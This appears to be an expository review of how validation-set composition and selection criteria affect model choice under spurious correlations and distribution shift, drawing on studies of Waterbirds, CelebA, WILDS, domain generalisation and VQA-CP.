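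The researchers then tested five more datasets and found inverse relations on four of them. One was Waterbirds, where they recorded accuracy at every epoch for several training methods with ten seeds each. In-distribution accuracy and worst-group accuracy were inversely related for both a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and linear classifiers on frozen features. They say the link between bird and background is reversed in the Waterbirds test set, but it is absent in the standard version. This error doesn't affect the result much, since worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the groups' proportions.

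Earlier studies may have missed the inverse pattern because of which models they compared. Teney and colleagues replotted their Camelyon17 results using only the models trained for ten epochs, with all ten original networks on one graph. The inverse pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different accuracy on shifted images. Tuning by in-distribution accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards the models that could have revealed a trade-off. They cite Spawrious, another benchmark for spurious correlations, whose creators tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, found that all of them scored 98–99%, and reported no correlation with accuracy on shifted data.

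The paper doesn't estimate how common inverse relations are, which its authors say is difficult. Positive relations also exist, sometimes on the same dataset. In the Waterbirds experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, choosing the learning rate and penalty for standard training by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%, compared with a mean of 27.2% across the candidates. Some of those settings probably trained badly, so a better average went with better accuracy on every group. Average accuracy on a skewed set is useful for rejecting such models, but it becomes misleading when the remaining candidates differ mainly in how much they rely on the shortcut.

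### Too few conflicting examples

A skewed validation set can also cause trouble for researchers who have group labels and don't use average accuracy. Delzer and Bender tested this case by giving each method 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a 98% correlation in the affected classes, which left each rare group with eight training images and only two validation images.

They used five datasets:

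- Squares consists of artificial images in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is irrelevant.
- CelebA Smiling adds a watermark to celebrity portraits and makes its opacity predict whether the person is smiling.
- CelebA Blond is a small, resampled version of the usual hair-colour task.
- Camelyon17 uses images from two hospitals, whose colours differ.
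- Follicles asks whether an ovarian follicle is growing, which correlates with its size.

The first four datasets each came in two versions, one with a rare group in both classes and one with a rare group in only one class. Follicles was too small to resample, so it kept its 1,507 images and its natural, weaker correlation. This made nine versions in total.

For each version, they trained one ResNet-18 in the standard way and kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. On the version of Squares with two rare groups, the selected network scored 97.5% on the validation set but 51.1% on the balanced test set, where its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. This is a familiar problem with average accuracy, which can hide poor performance on rare groups.

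They then applied five correction methods to the same starting networks. Two were Deep Feature Reweighting and group DRO. The other three came from research on explaining what networks rely on:

- Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the irrelevant feature, and removes it.
- Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) finds a similar direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
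- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher checks whether the correct label has really changed. If it hasn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

For every method except CFKD, the researchers chose settings and checkpoints by average group accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies on the validation set. Each group counts equally however small it is, which removes the shortcut's advantage. The table gives test results averaged over the nine versions. Methods that need group labels used the true ones.

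| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions, but it also had the most outside help. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the correlation, used in place of a human expert, and its feedback guided both the training and the choice of checkpoint. Bender also co-wrote the paper that introduced CFKD.

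Deep Feature Reweighting, on the other hand, was at a disadvantage. On every dataset except Follicles, it had only eight images per group. These came from the training set, and the starting network usually already classified them perfectly, so there was little left for the last layer to learn. The method's designers recommend held-out images, but Delzer and Bender wanted to give every method the same data.

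A rare group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On the Camelyon17 version with two rare groups, the starting network got both images right in one rare group and both wrong in the other, which gave it an average group accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 55.3% on the test set.

Several results suggest that the best validation score often didn't identify the best model on the test set:

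- On one version of CelebA Smiling, Deep Feature Reweighting's selected model had a lower average group accuracy than the network it was meant to correct, 58.2% compared with 59.4%.
- On the other version, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with true group labels. With estimated labels, it reached 40.8%, although only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.
- On Squares with two rare groups, the estimated labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet using them raised RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy from 53.6% to 75.2%.

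Less accurate labels shouldn't make a model better. Delzer and Bender think these fluctuations most likely occurred because the validation sets had only two images per rare group. Randomness in training could also have contributed. Repeating each run with several seeds, and scoring every candidate on the test set, would show how much of the variation came from selection.

### More data reduces the noise but not the bias

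The invented models X and Y show how this noise differs from the bias in average accuracy. X, which relies on the shortcut, is six points better than Y on aligned examples and 45 points worse on conflicting ones. Suppose a researcher compares them on a validation set with Delzer and Bender's proportions, 98 images in each common group and two in each rare one. The table shows how often X would win if the two models' errors were independent.

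| Selection by | 200 validation images | 2,000 validation images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy | 99% | almost always |
| Average group accuracy | 14% | almost never |

Selecting by average group accuracy picks the wrong model only by chance, so ten times as many images would practically solve the problem. Selecting by average accuracy tends to pick the wrong model, and more images make that error more likely. A hospital that collected another 1,800 scans from the same two machines could choose well if someone labelled the groups. Without those labels, the extra scans would make it more likely to choose X, the wrong model.

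## Ways to choose a model without group labels

Several teams have tried to choose Model Y over Model X without labelling any groups. Their substitutes for worst-group accuracy use only the images, the class labels and the predictions of trained networks. Each substitute depends on an assumption about how these relate to the groups. Some of the supporting results come from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, so we also need to check whether the substitutes work at the training proportions.

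### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy. Researchers compute accuracy separately for each class and choose the model whose lowest class accuracy is highest:

$$\min_y A_y,\qquad A_y=\sum_z p(z\mid y)\,a_{y,z}.$$

Here $a_{y,z}$ is the accuracy on examples of class $y$ with irrelevant feature $z$, and $p(z\mid y)$ is that group's share of the class in the validation set.

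In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets. In one experiment, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how far worst-group test accuracy fell below that of an oracle, which always picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Loss with worst-class accuracy | Loss with average accuracy |
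|---|---:|---:|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Yang and colleagues list class imbalance as a feature of the first four datasets but not of the last two. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy saved at least 10 points on each of the first four, but only 4.2 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.4 on MetaShift. This suggests that most of the benefit is due to class imbalance.

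A hypothetical classifier for CelebA shows why. It scores each face and predicts "blond" when the score is above a threshold. A high threshold gives good average accuracy because blond people are rare. The table compares a high and a low threshold for the same network, using CelebA's training proportions.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dark-haired women | 98% | 84% |
| Dark-haired men | 100% | 98% |
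| Blond women | 84% | 98% |
| Blond men | 50% | 84% |
| Average accuracy | 96.4% | 91.7% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 82.1% | 90.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 84% |

Selecting by average accuracy gives the high threshold, while selecting by worst-class accuracy gives the low one. Blond men make up only about 6% of the blond class, so their accuracy hardly affects accuracy on the class as a whole. Selecting by worst-class accuracy still gives the right model here because lowering the threshold raises accuracy for both blond women and blond men.

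Worst-class accuracy fails as a selection criterion when models are equally accurate on both classes and the shortcut harms both. Suppose two classes are the same size, 95% of the examples in each are aligned, and Models X and Y have the same accuracies as before in both classes. Worst-class accuracy then equals average accuracy, so it selects X, which relies on the shortcut, whereas on a balanced set it would select Y.

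Worst-class accuracy has therefore worked in one test on skewed data, since CelebA's validation set keeps the training set's spurious correlation. But the results on CelebA varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points around the mean loss of 5.0. Waterbirds is not among the six datasets in the table. A good stopping rule doesn't guarantee good hyperparameters. In Yang and colleagues' main results without group labels, Just Train Twice reached only 48.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, below the 57.6% of standard training. Its designers had reached 81.1% by tuning with group labels, though they used a different training recipe.

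### Groups inferred from mistakes

Just Train Twice looks for conflicting training examples among a network's mistakes. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, use mistakes to build groups in the validation set. Their method, Antigone, works as follows:

1. Train standard networks with different hyperparameters and stopping points.
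2. For each network, separate the validation images it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
3. Average the images in each set, pixel by pixel, and keep the network whose two mean images are furthest apart.
4. Divide each class into that network's correct and incorrect images, and treat the resulting sets as groups when tuning another method.

If $C_\gamma$ and $I_\gamma$ are the correct and incorrect sets of the network with settings $\gamma$, and $\mu$ is the mean image, step 3 chooses

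$$\gamma^*=\arg\max_\gamma\ \lVert \mu(C_\gamma)-\mu(I_\gamma)\rVert_2 .$$

The chosen network's mistakes then define the groups for selecting a model $f$ by

$$\min_{y,\,s}\ \operatorname{acc}\big(f;\ \{i: y_i=y,\ s_i=s\}\big),$$

where $s_i$ records whether the chosen network classified image $i$ correctly.

Step 3 assumes that the correct and incorrect sets are noisy versions of the real groups. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the correct set belongs to the group the network does badly on, and a fraction $\beta$ of the incorrect set belongs to the group it does well on. If the misplaced images are typical of their groups, the distance between the two sets' mean images is $|1-\alpha-\beta|$ times the distance between the true group means. The true group means are fixed, so as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the network with the greatest distance between its sets has the least total noise,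 $\alpha+\beta$. In practice, the misplaced images aren't typical, because networks misclassify unusual images more often. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the theoretical guarantee carries over.

On CelebA, men made up 65% of the blond people in the incorrect set and 4% of those in the correct set. Overall, the inferred labels were 81% accurate on Waterbirds and 60% on CelebA.

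Restoring the correlation makes groups based on mistakes less pure. Suppose the network that defines the groups misclassifies a fraction $e_a$ of aligned examples and $e_c$ of conflicting ones. If a share $r$ of the validation set is aligned, the share of its mistakes that are conflicting examples is

$$\frac{(1-r)\,e_c}{(1-r)\,e_c+r\,e_a}.$$

| Network that defines the groups | Balanced set | 95% aligned |
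|---|---:|---:|
| Model X (relies on the shortcut) | 98% | 76% |
| Model Y (relies less on it) | 68% | 10% |

At the training proportions, Model X's mistakes are still a fairly good guide to the conflicting examples, while Model Y's are nearly useless. Whether the criterion still works after resampling therefore depends on finding a network whose mistakes are concentrated on those examples.

### Worst-environment accuracy

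Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use a different way of splitting the validation set. They call the resulting parts environments, and their method EVaLS, short for Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling:

1. Train a standard network and divide the validation set randomly in two.
2. In the first half, take the $k$ images with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class, and refit the last layer to them.
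3. Split the second half into two environments, and divide each by class.
4. Repeat step 2 with different values of $k$ and of the penalty on the weights, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

With $S_{e,y}$ for the images of class $y$ in environment $e$, the criterion is

$$\min_{e,\,y}\ \frac{1}{|S_{e,y}|}\sum_{i\in S_{e,y}}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

To form the environments, Ghaznavi and colleagues use an earlier method called Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). It gives each image a probability $q_i$ of belonging to an environment and adjusts these probabilities to maximise

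$$\left|\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right|_{w=1},$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ is the standard network's output. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if all the outputs became slightly larger. Larger outputs make the network more confident, which lowers the loss on images it classifies correctly and raises it on images it gets wrong. Images with opposite effects therefore tend to end up in different environments.

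The criterion assumes that the environments contain different proportions of conflicting examples. Between the two environments, those proportions differed by 50.5 percentage points among waterbirds and by 14.1 among blond people in CelebA. For the classes they report from CivilComments and MultiNLI, Ghaznavi and colleagues found differences of only about one or two points, and they consider both datasets outside the method's scope.

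EVaLS reached 88.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. According to an appendix in the EVaLS paper, the Waterbirds validation set was balanced, and EVaLS also fits its last layer to part of that set. LaBonte and colleagues got 92.6% on Waterbirds by balancing only the classes before refitting the last layer, so EVaLS's Waterbirds result is weak evidence that either its sampling or its environments help. On CelebA, where the validation set is skewed, balancing only the classes gave 73.7%, almost 12 points below EVaLS. The CelebA comparison is more informative, although the training recipes differ.

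EVaLS would probably not work on a Waterbirds validation set subsampled to the training proportions. That set has seven waterbirds on land, split between the two halves, and the smallest $k$ that Ghaznavi and colleagues tried was 20. The high-loss waterbirds would therefore be mostly aligned images. Half of the CelebA validation set still has about 91 blond men, so the method can work there despite the skew.

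### Comparing inferred groups with true ones

One way to evaluate a criterion is to tune the same method twice, once with the inferred groups and once with true group labels. Both teams did this with Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which refits the last layer to held-out training images, giving more weight to those the original network classified with the least confidence. AFR doesn't fit anything to validation data, so the comparison mostly reflects model selection. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

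| Method | Groups used for selection | Waterbirds, inferred | Waterbirds, true | CelebA, inferred | CelebA, true |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AFR | Antigone | 82% | 84% | 81% | 82% |
| AFR | EIIL | 82.6% | 90.4% | 72.5% | 82.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | EIIL | 92.2% | 92.9% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| EVaLS | EIIL | 88.4% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |

Using Antigone instead of true group labels lowered AFR's worst-group accuracy by one or two points, while using EIIL environments lowered it by eight points on Waterbirds and more than nine on CelebA. But on Waterbirds, Veldanda and colleagues' version of AFR scored six points lower with true labels than the version tested with EIIL, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Antigone did less well with Just Train Twice, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached at most 68.1%, compared with 78.6% with true labels and 38.7% for standard training.

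EVaLS lost very little when it used environments for selection, perhaps partly because its settings matter less. A poor selection criterion can do only limited damage when even the worst candidate is fairly good, and Ghaznavi and colleagues report a gap of about 10 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA between the best and worst settings on the validation set.

Group labels can mislead if they describe the wrong feature. To test this, Ghaznavi and colleagues placed photographs of vehicles or animals above a small coloured image of a digit or a piece of clothing. Both the type and the colour of the small image were correlated with the class, but the group labels recorded only the type. When colour matched the class in 95% of training images, Deep Feature Reweighting reached 42.7% worst-group accuracy using these labels. EVaLS reached 48.5% when it used the labels only to select a model, and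 51.2% without them. A selection criterion based on a network's own behaviour can respond to a shortcut that nobody has annotated.

### A deliberately weak classifier

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, infer groups from a classifier designed to learn the shortcut. They first train a network on the images without class labels (self-supervised learning). They then freeze it and train a single linear layer on its features to predict the class. Such a simple classifier can't easily memorise exceptions to the shortcut, so its mistakes should mostly be conflicting examples.

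The same classifier serves two purposes. In training, they add a correction to the main network's score for each class $y$, equal to

$$\eta\log\hat p(y\mid b),$$

where $b$ is the class the weak classifier predicts, $\hat p$ is estimated from the training data and $\eta$ is a hyperparameter. The correction already accounts for what the weak classifier can predict, so the main network has to learn from what is left. They remove the correction at test time.

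For validation, they group images by true class $y$ and predicted class $b$. With $K$ classes and $S_{y,b}$ for the images in each group, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,b}}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

On Waterbirds and CelebA, they used the lowest group accuracy instead of the mean.

With two classes, these are the same kind of groups as Antigone's, since each class divides into images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong. But the mistakes come from a different network, and the choice of network can greatly affect the result. When Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced EVaLS's environments with groups split by whether a fully trained network classified each image correctly, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 85.3% to 48.4%. They suggest that a well-trained network's mistakes include mislabelled and corrupted images, and that a model that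 does well on those isn't necessarily robust. Accuracy was 78.1% when they gave the network a random last layer and split by its mistakes instead.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the effect of the weak classifier on a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which the type of image corruption matched the class in 99% of training images. Across many hyperparameter settings, the correlation between their validation score and balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the self-supervised network and 0.69 with a fully supervised one. The difference is in the direction they expected, but the confidence intervals overlap. They argue that if the classifier that defines the groups can fit the whole training set, the validation score becomes ordinary accuracy on data like the training data.

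The full method, uLA, reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A related method that used group labels for validation reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

The Waterbirds result tests less of the method than the results on the other datasets. Tsirigotis and colleagues used the original balanced validation set to search 128 hyperparameter settings. They also used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of their own self-supervised network. The validation data for CelebA and the artificial datasets keep the training correlation, so those results don't depend on a balanced set. If the Waterbirds validation data were resampled, the score would still count each inferred group equally, but the groups would be less pure and the rarest would contain only a few birds.

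Tsirigotis and colleagues' hardest test removes some groups from both training and validation. The task is to identify the shape of an object held by a robotic arm. There are six shapes and six colours, and in one version each shape appears in only three of the colours until the test. True group labels can't help with selection because the validation set has no images of the missing combinations. uLA averaged 80.5% across all combinations, compared with 47.7% for standard training and 46.0% for group DRO. They attribute this gain to self-supervised pretraining, so the result shows that the whole method can work without a shifted validation set but provides little evidence about the selection criterion.

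### Removing the choice of when to stop

TAB avoided choosing when to collect a network's mistakes by recording its losses throughout training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes waiting until the network has converged:

1. Train a standard network until it fits the training data.
2. Blur each training image and flag it if the predicted class changes.
3. Divide each class into flagged and unflagged images.
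4. Train a new network from the same starting point, drawing equally often from each of the four sets.

The method assumes that the network classifies aligned images with one general rule but memorises conflicting images individually, and that memorised predictions are easier to change. On Waterbirds, the blur flagged about 70% of the images in each conflicting group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because aligned images are so common, they still made up 293 of the 462 flagged images.

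Sampling equally from the four sets therefore makes the groups more balanced, but not equal. Kumar's figures imply that conflicting images rise from about 5% of each class to roughly 18% of the landbirds drawn and 26% of the waterbirds. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% for waterbirds on land, the worst group in both cases, but only from 77.8% to 81.0% for landbirds on water. Using true group labels instead of the flags raised accuracy for waterbirds on land to 85.8%.

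The method has no stopping epoch for collecting mistakes and no cutoff on a continuous score, but it has other settings. Kumar set the blur width to 21 pixels, using a rule of thumb of about a tenth of the image width, and didn't test other widths in this experiment. Kumar doesn't explain how the optimiser settings and number of epochs were chosen, or whether validation scores were used to choose the final networks. If they were, the method could still have used information from the balanced set. Otherwise, resampling the validation set would change nothing.

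The choice of blur may also favour this benchmark. Kumar chose it to destroy fine detail while keeping coarse structure and colour. In Waterbirds, that probably removes much of what identifies the bird but leaves a recognisable forest or lake. Predictions on conflicting images could then change because only the background remains, whether or not the network had memorised those images. If the shortcut were a fine texture or a faint watermark, the same blur could remove it, and the method could flag aligned images instead. Kumar tested only Waterbirds, with one run of each network, and says that a comparison with other methods under matched conditions is still missing.

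A method can also depend on a setting that is difficult to choose, even if its designers have already fixed it. Tsirigotis and colleagues list MaskTune at 86.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and say that it needs no validation procedure. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues searched over MaskTune's masking threshold using reweighted validation data, the selected model reached 35.7%, though the two results come from different recipes.

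### No group labels and no privileged information

A method that selects models without group labels still uses privileged information if its validation set is balanced. EVaLS and uLA both select models this way on Waterbirds, although their results tables mark them as not using validation group labels.

Kumar's three networks show how much the balanced set can help in choosing a model. The paper gives each network's test accuracy on all four groups, which is enough to calculate its score under different selection criteria and group proportions in the validation set.

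| Criterion | Standard training | Flagged images | True group labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst-group accuracy | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Average accuracy, balanced set | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Average accuracy, training proportions | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Worst-class accuracy, balanced set | 75.5% | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Worst-class accuracy, training proportions | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.6% |

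On the balanced set, plain average accuracy ranks the three networks correctly without group labels or inferred groups. At the training proportions, it reverses the order. Worst-class accuracy does somewhat better at those proportions because it ranks the network trained with flagged images first, but it ranks the best network last. The differences between its three scores are also small enough that they could be noise in a validation set with a few hundred waterbirds.

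Plain average accuracy is therefore a useful control for any new criterion tested on the balanced Waterbirds validation set. If average accuracy selects equally good models from the same candidates, the balanced images explain the new criterion's result. Repeating the selection on a validation set with the same group proportions as the training set would then show whether the new criterion works without balanced data.

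## When a shifted validation set is a fair assumption

Many developers know roughly how their data will change and can prepare for it, so the leakage argument doesn't justify requiring every benchmark to keep the training correlation in its validation set. For example, a team that trains a tumour classifier on scans from two hospitals can ask a third hospital for a few dozen labelled scans before releasing the model. A benchmark that excludes such data from validation tests how well methods work without it, even though the team could get it.

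*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) raises a similar doubt about benchmarks in which models are trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. It points out that the easiest approach for anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a small set of them.

The shifted validation set can be very small. Suppose a developer has to choose between two hypothetical models, X and Y, whose errors are independent, and X relies more on the shortcut. On 40 balanced images, 20 aligned and 20 conflicting, Y would have the higher average accuracy about 99% of the time. On 200 images with a 98% correlation, X would have the higher accuracy about 99% of the time.

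Knowing the likely shift can help a team even without new data. If the team has group labels, it can reweight a skewed validation set to imitate a balanced one. This is the reverse of the procedure for restoring the correlation. The result is noisy because a few images carry much of the weight. In the skewed Waterbirds subsample of 603 images, the 30 conflicting images would carry half the weight, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 114.

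### Declaring and crediting the extra data

Those 40 balanced images still provide information about a model's errors, so researchers can't claim that a method that relied on them works without knowledge of the shortcut. Researchers who allow a shifted validation set therefore have to disclose it, give every method they compare the same access, and count it as supervision.

Counting a shifted validation set as supervision raises the standard a new method has to meet, because a team with labelled balanced images could train on them as well as use them for model selection. LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by refitting only the last layer on such images. A more elaborate method that uses the same images only for selection should be compared with that figure.

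### Selection rules as part of the method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and is tested on one it has never seen. They argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Both require an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They therefore consider a method incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

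They compared three selection rules:

- In training-domain validation, researchers hold out part of every training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions.
- In leave-one-domain-out validation, they train several models with the same hyperparameters, leaving out a different training domain each time. They choose the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains, then retrain on all of them. This assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
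- In test-domain validation, they choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

Choosing a model on a skewed validation set is a form of training-domain validation, while choosing one on the balanced Waterbirds validation set is close to test-domain validation. Leave-one-domain-out validation has no direct equivalent on Waterbirds because the benchmark has only one training distribution.

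Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn as the test domain. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table shows average test accuracy for standard training, group DRO and Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM). IRM aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. In Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label, but the link between them changes across domains.

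| Dataset | Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured MNIST | Standard training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | Group DRO | 52.0% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Mean of all seven | Standard training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Mean of all seven | Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mean of all seven | IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

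On Coloured MNIST, whether IRM improves on standard training depends on the selection rule. It does no better under training-domain validation but leads by 11.7 points under test-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who reported these results, also co-wrote the paper that introduced IRM, so they had no obvious reason to play down its advantage.

These figures also show why all methods need access to the same kind of validation data. If a paper compared IRM under test-domain validation with standard training under training-domain validation, IRM would appear to lead by 18.2 points, but 6.5 of those points would come from giving IRM better validation data.

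The choice of rule matters less on most of the other datasets. For standard training, switching from training-domain to test-domain validation added 6.5 points on Coloured MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different camera locations), but at most 1.4 on any of the other five. Averaged over the six datasets apart from Coloured MNIST, standard training beats IRM by one or two points under every rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Coloured MNIST is the only dataset where the domain changes how images relate to labels, which may explain why the choice of rule matters so much there.

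"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" limits each method to 20 queries of the test-domain validation set, one for the final checkpoint of each hyperparameter setting. Choosing among 20 finished models reveals at most 4.3 bits of information about the test domain. The limit can make a method look worse than it is, since the 20 settings may not include a good one. As an alternative, the paper suggests adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, a technique from differential privacy.

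They advise researchers to label any result that depends on test-domain validation as an oracle result, to state how they limited access to the test domain, and never to compare that result with a baseline tuned without that access.

### Validation data from other hospitals and cameras

A shifted validation set doesn't have to follow the test distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice and supplies shifted validation sets with them. In its wildlife dataset, the training photographs come from 243 camera traps, the validation photographs from 32 others, and the test photographs from another 48. Another of the datasets, Camelyon17, has training data from three hospitals, validation data from a fourth and test data from a fifth.

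This arrangement lets researchers see how a model performs on data from a new camera or hospital without showing them the cameras or hospital in the test set. It still reveals something, though less than the balanced Waterbirds set does. Koh and colleagues concede that even standard training may use metadata "implicitly (but mildly)" through model selection. The metadata was used to decide which cameras or hospitals went into the validation set, and some selection measures, such as accuracy in the worst region, also need it. Koh and colleagues expect this use of metadata to improve results on shifted data.

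To see how much the choice of validation set mattered, they tuned standard training twice, once on in-distribution validation data and once on the shifted validation set. The table gives the scores on in-distribution and shifted data. Each dataset has its own measure, and higher is better on all of them.

| Dataset | Measure | In-distribution score, tuned in-distribution | In-distribution score, tuned on shifted set | Shifted score, tuned in-distribution | Shifted score, tuned on shifted set |
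|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| iWildCam (animal species) | F1 score averaged over species | 47.2 | 47.0 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Accuracy | 98.7 | 93.2 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| FMoW (land use) | Accuracy in worst region | 58.0 | 57.4 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap (wealth) | Correlation in worse of urban and rural areas | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon (review sentiment) | Accuracy for 10th-percentile user | 72.0 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
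| Py150 (code completion) | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.6 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 67.9 |

It seems fair to say that tuning on the shifted set helped "mildly". It improved results on three datasets and made no difference on the other three. The largest gain was 4.5 points on Camelyon17, where in-distribution performance fell by 5.5 points. Results on that dataset vary so much between runs that the gain is less than twice its standard error.

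A shifted validation set may not be a fair assumption for spurious correlations like the one in Waterbirds. The six WILDS datasets that Koh and colleagues included all test models on new cameras, hospitals, time periods, countries, users or code repositories. They left out CivilComments, the WILDS dataset most like Waterbirds, because its validation set already has the same distribution as its training set. For CivilComments they select models by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels rather than shifted data.

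Camelyon17 also shows that a shifted validation set can represent the wrong shift. The selected models averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital but only 70.3% at the test hospital. Some combinations of hyperparameters and random seed did well at both, but Koh and colleagues couldn't reliably identify them from the training and validation data.

Moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set helped much more. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the moved slide held only about 6% of the test images. This supports the practical objection to banning shifted data, but the gain came from training on the slide, so a benchmark that allowed this would have to count the slide as training data.

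Koh and colleagues note that their results seem to contradict those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that training-domain validation usually did better than leave-one-domain-out validation. One possible reason is that the domains in the earlier study were fewer and less alike. A model's accuracy on cartoons may poorly predict its accuracy on photographs, while its accuracy on images from one group of camera traps may be a good predictor of its accuracy on images from another.

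Giving every method the same validation set also doesn't guarantee equally thorough tuning. For most settings, Koh and colleagues reused the values that worked best for standard training. They searched over the strength of IRM's penalty but left group DRO's own setting at its default. Their comparison may therefore slightly favour standard training.

### Tuning on the test set

Declaring access to shifted data isn't enough if researchers choose models on the test set. This happened with VQA-CP, a visual question-answering benchmark with no official validation set. Its builders sorted questions into 65 types by their opening words, then put each combination of question type and answer entirely in either the training or the test set. So if "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is likely to be the usual answer in the test set.

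*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes several deliberately useless methods that exploit this. One ignores the image and uses only the opening words of the question. It picks a random answer, favouring those that were rare for that type of question in training. Another uses a standard network but outputs the second-ranked answer instead of the top-ranked answer.

The table compares them on questions held out from the training set and on the test set. "Other" questions have answers that are not yes, no, or a number.

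| Method | Held-out: yes/no | Held-out: number | Held-out: other | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random answers, training frequencies | 70.1% | 32.8% | 10.6% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard network | 79.5% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Standard network, top answer discarded | 44.1% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

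The best published methods in the comparison scored 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions. Inverted random answers scored higher on both, although producing them requires no understanding of the images.

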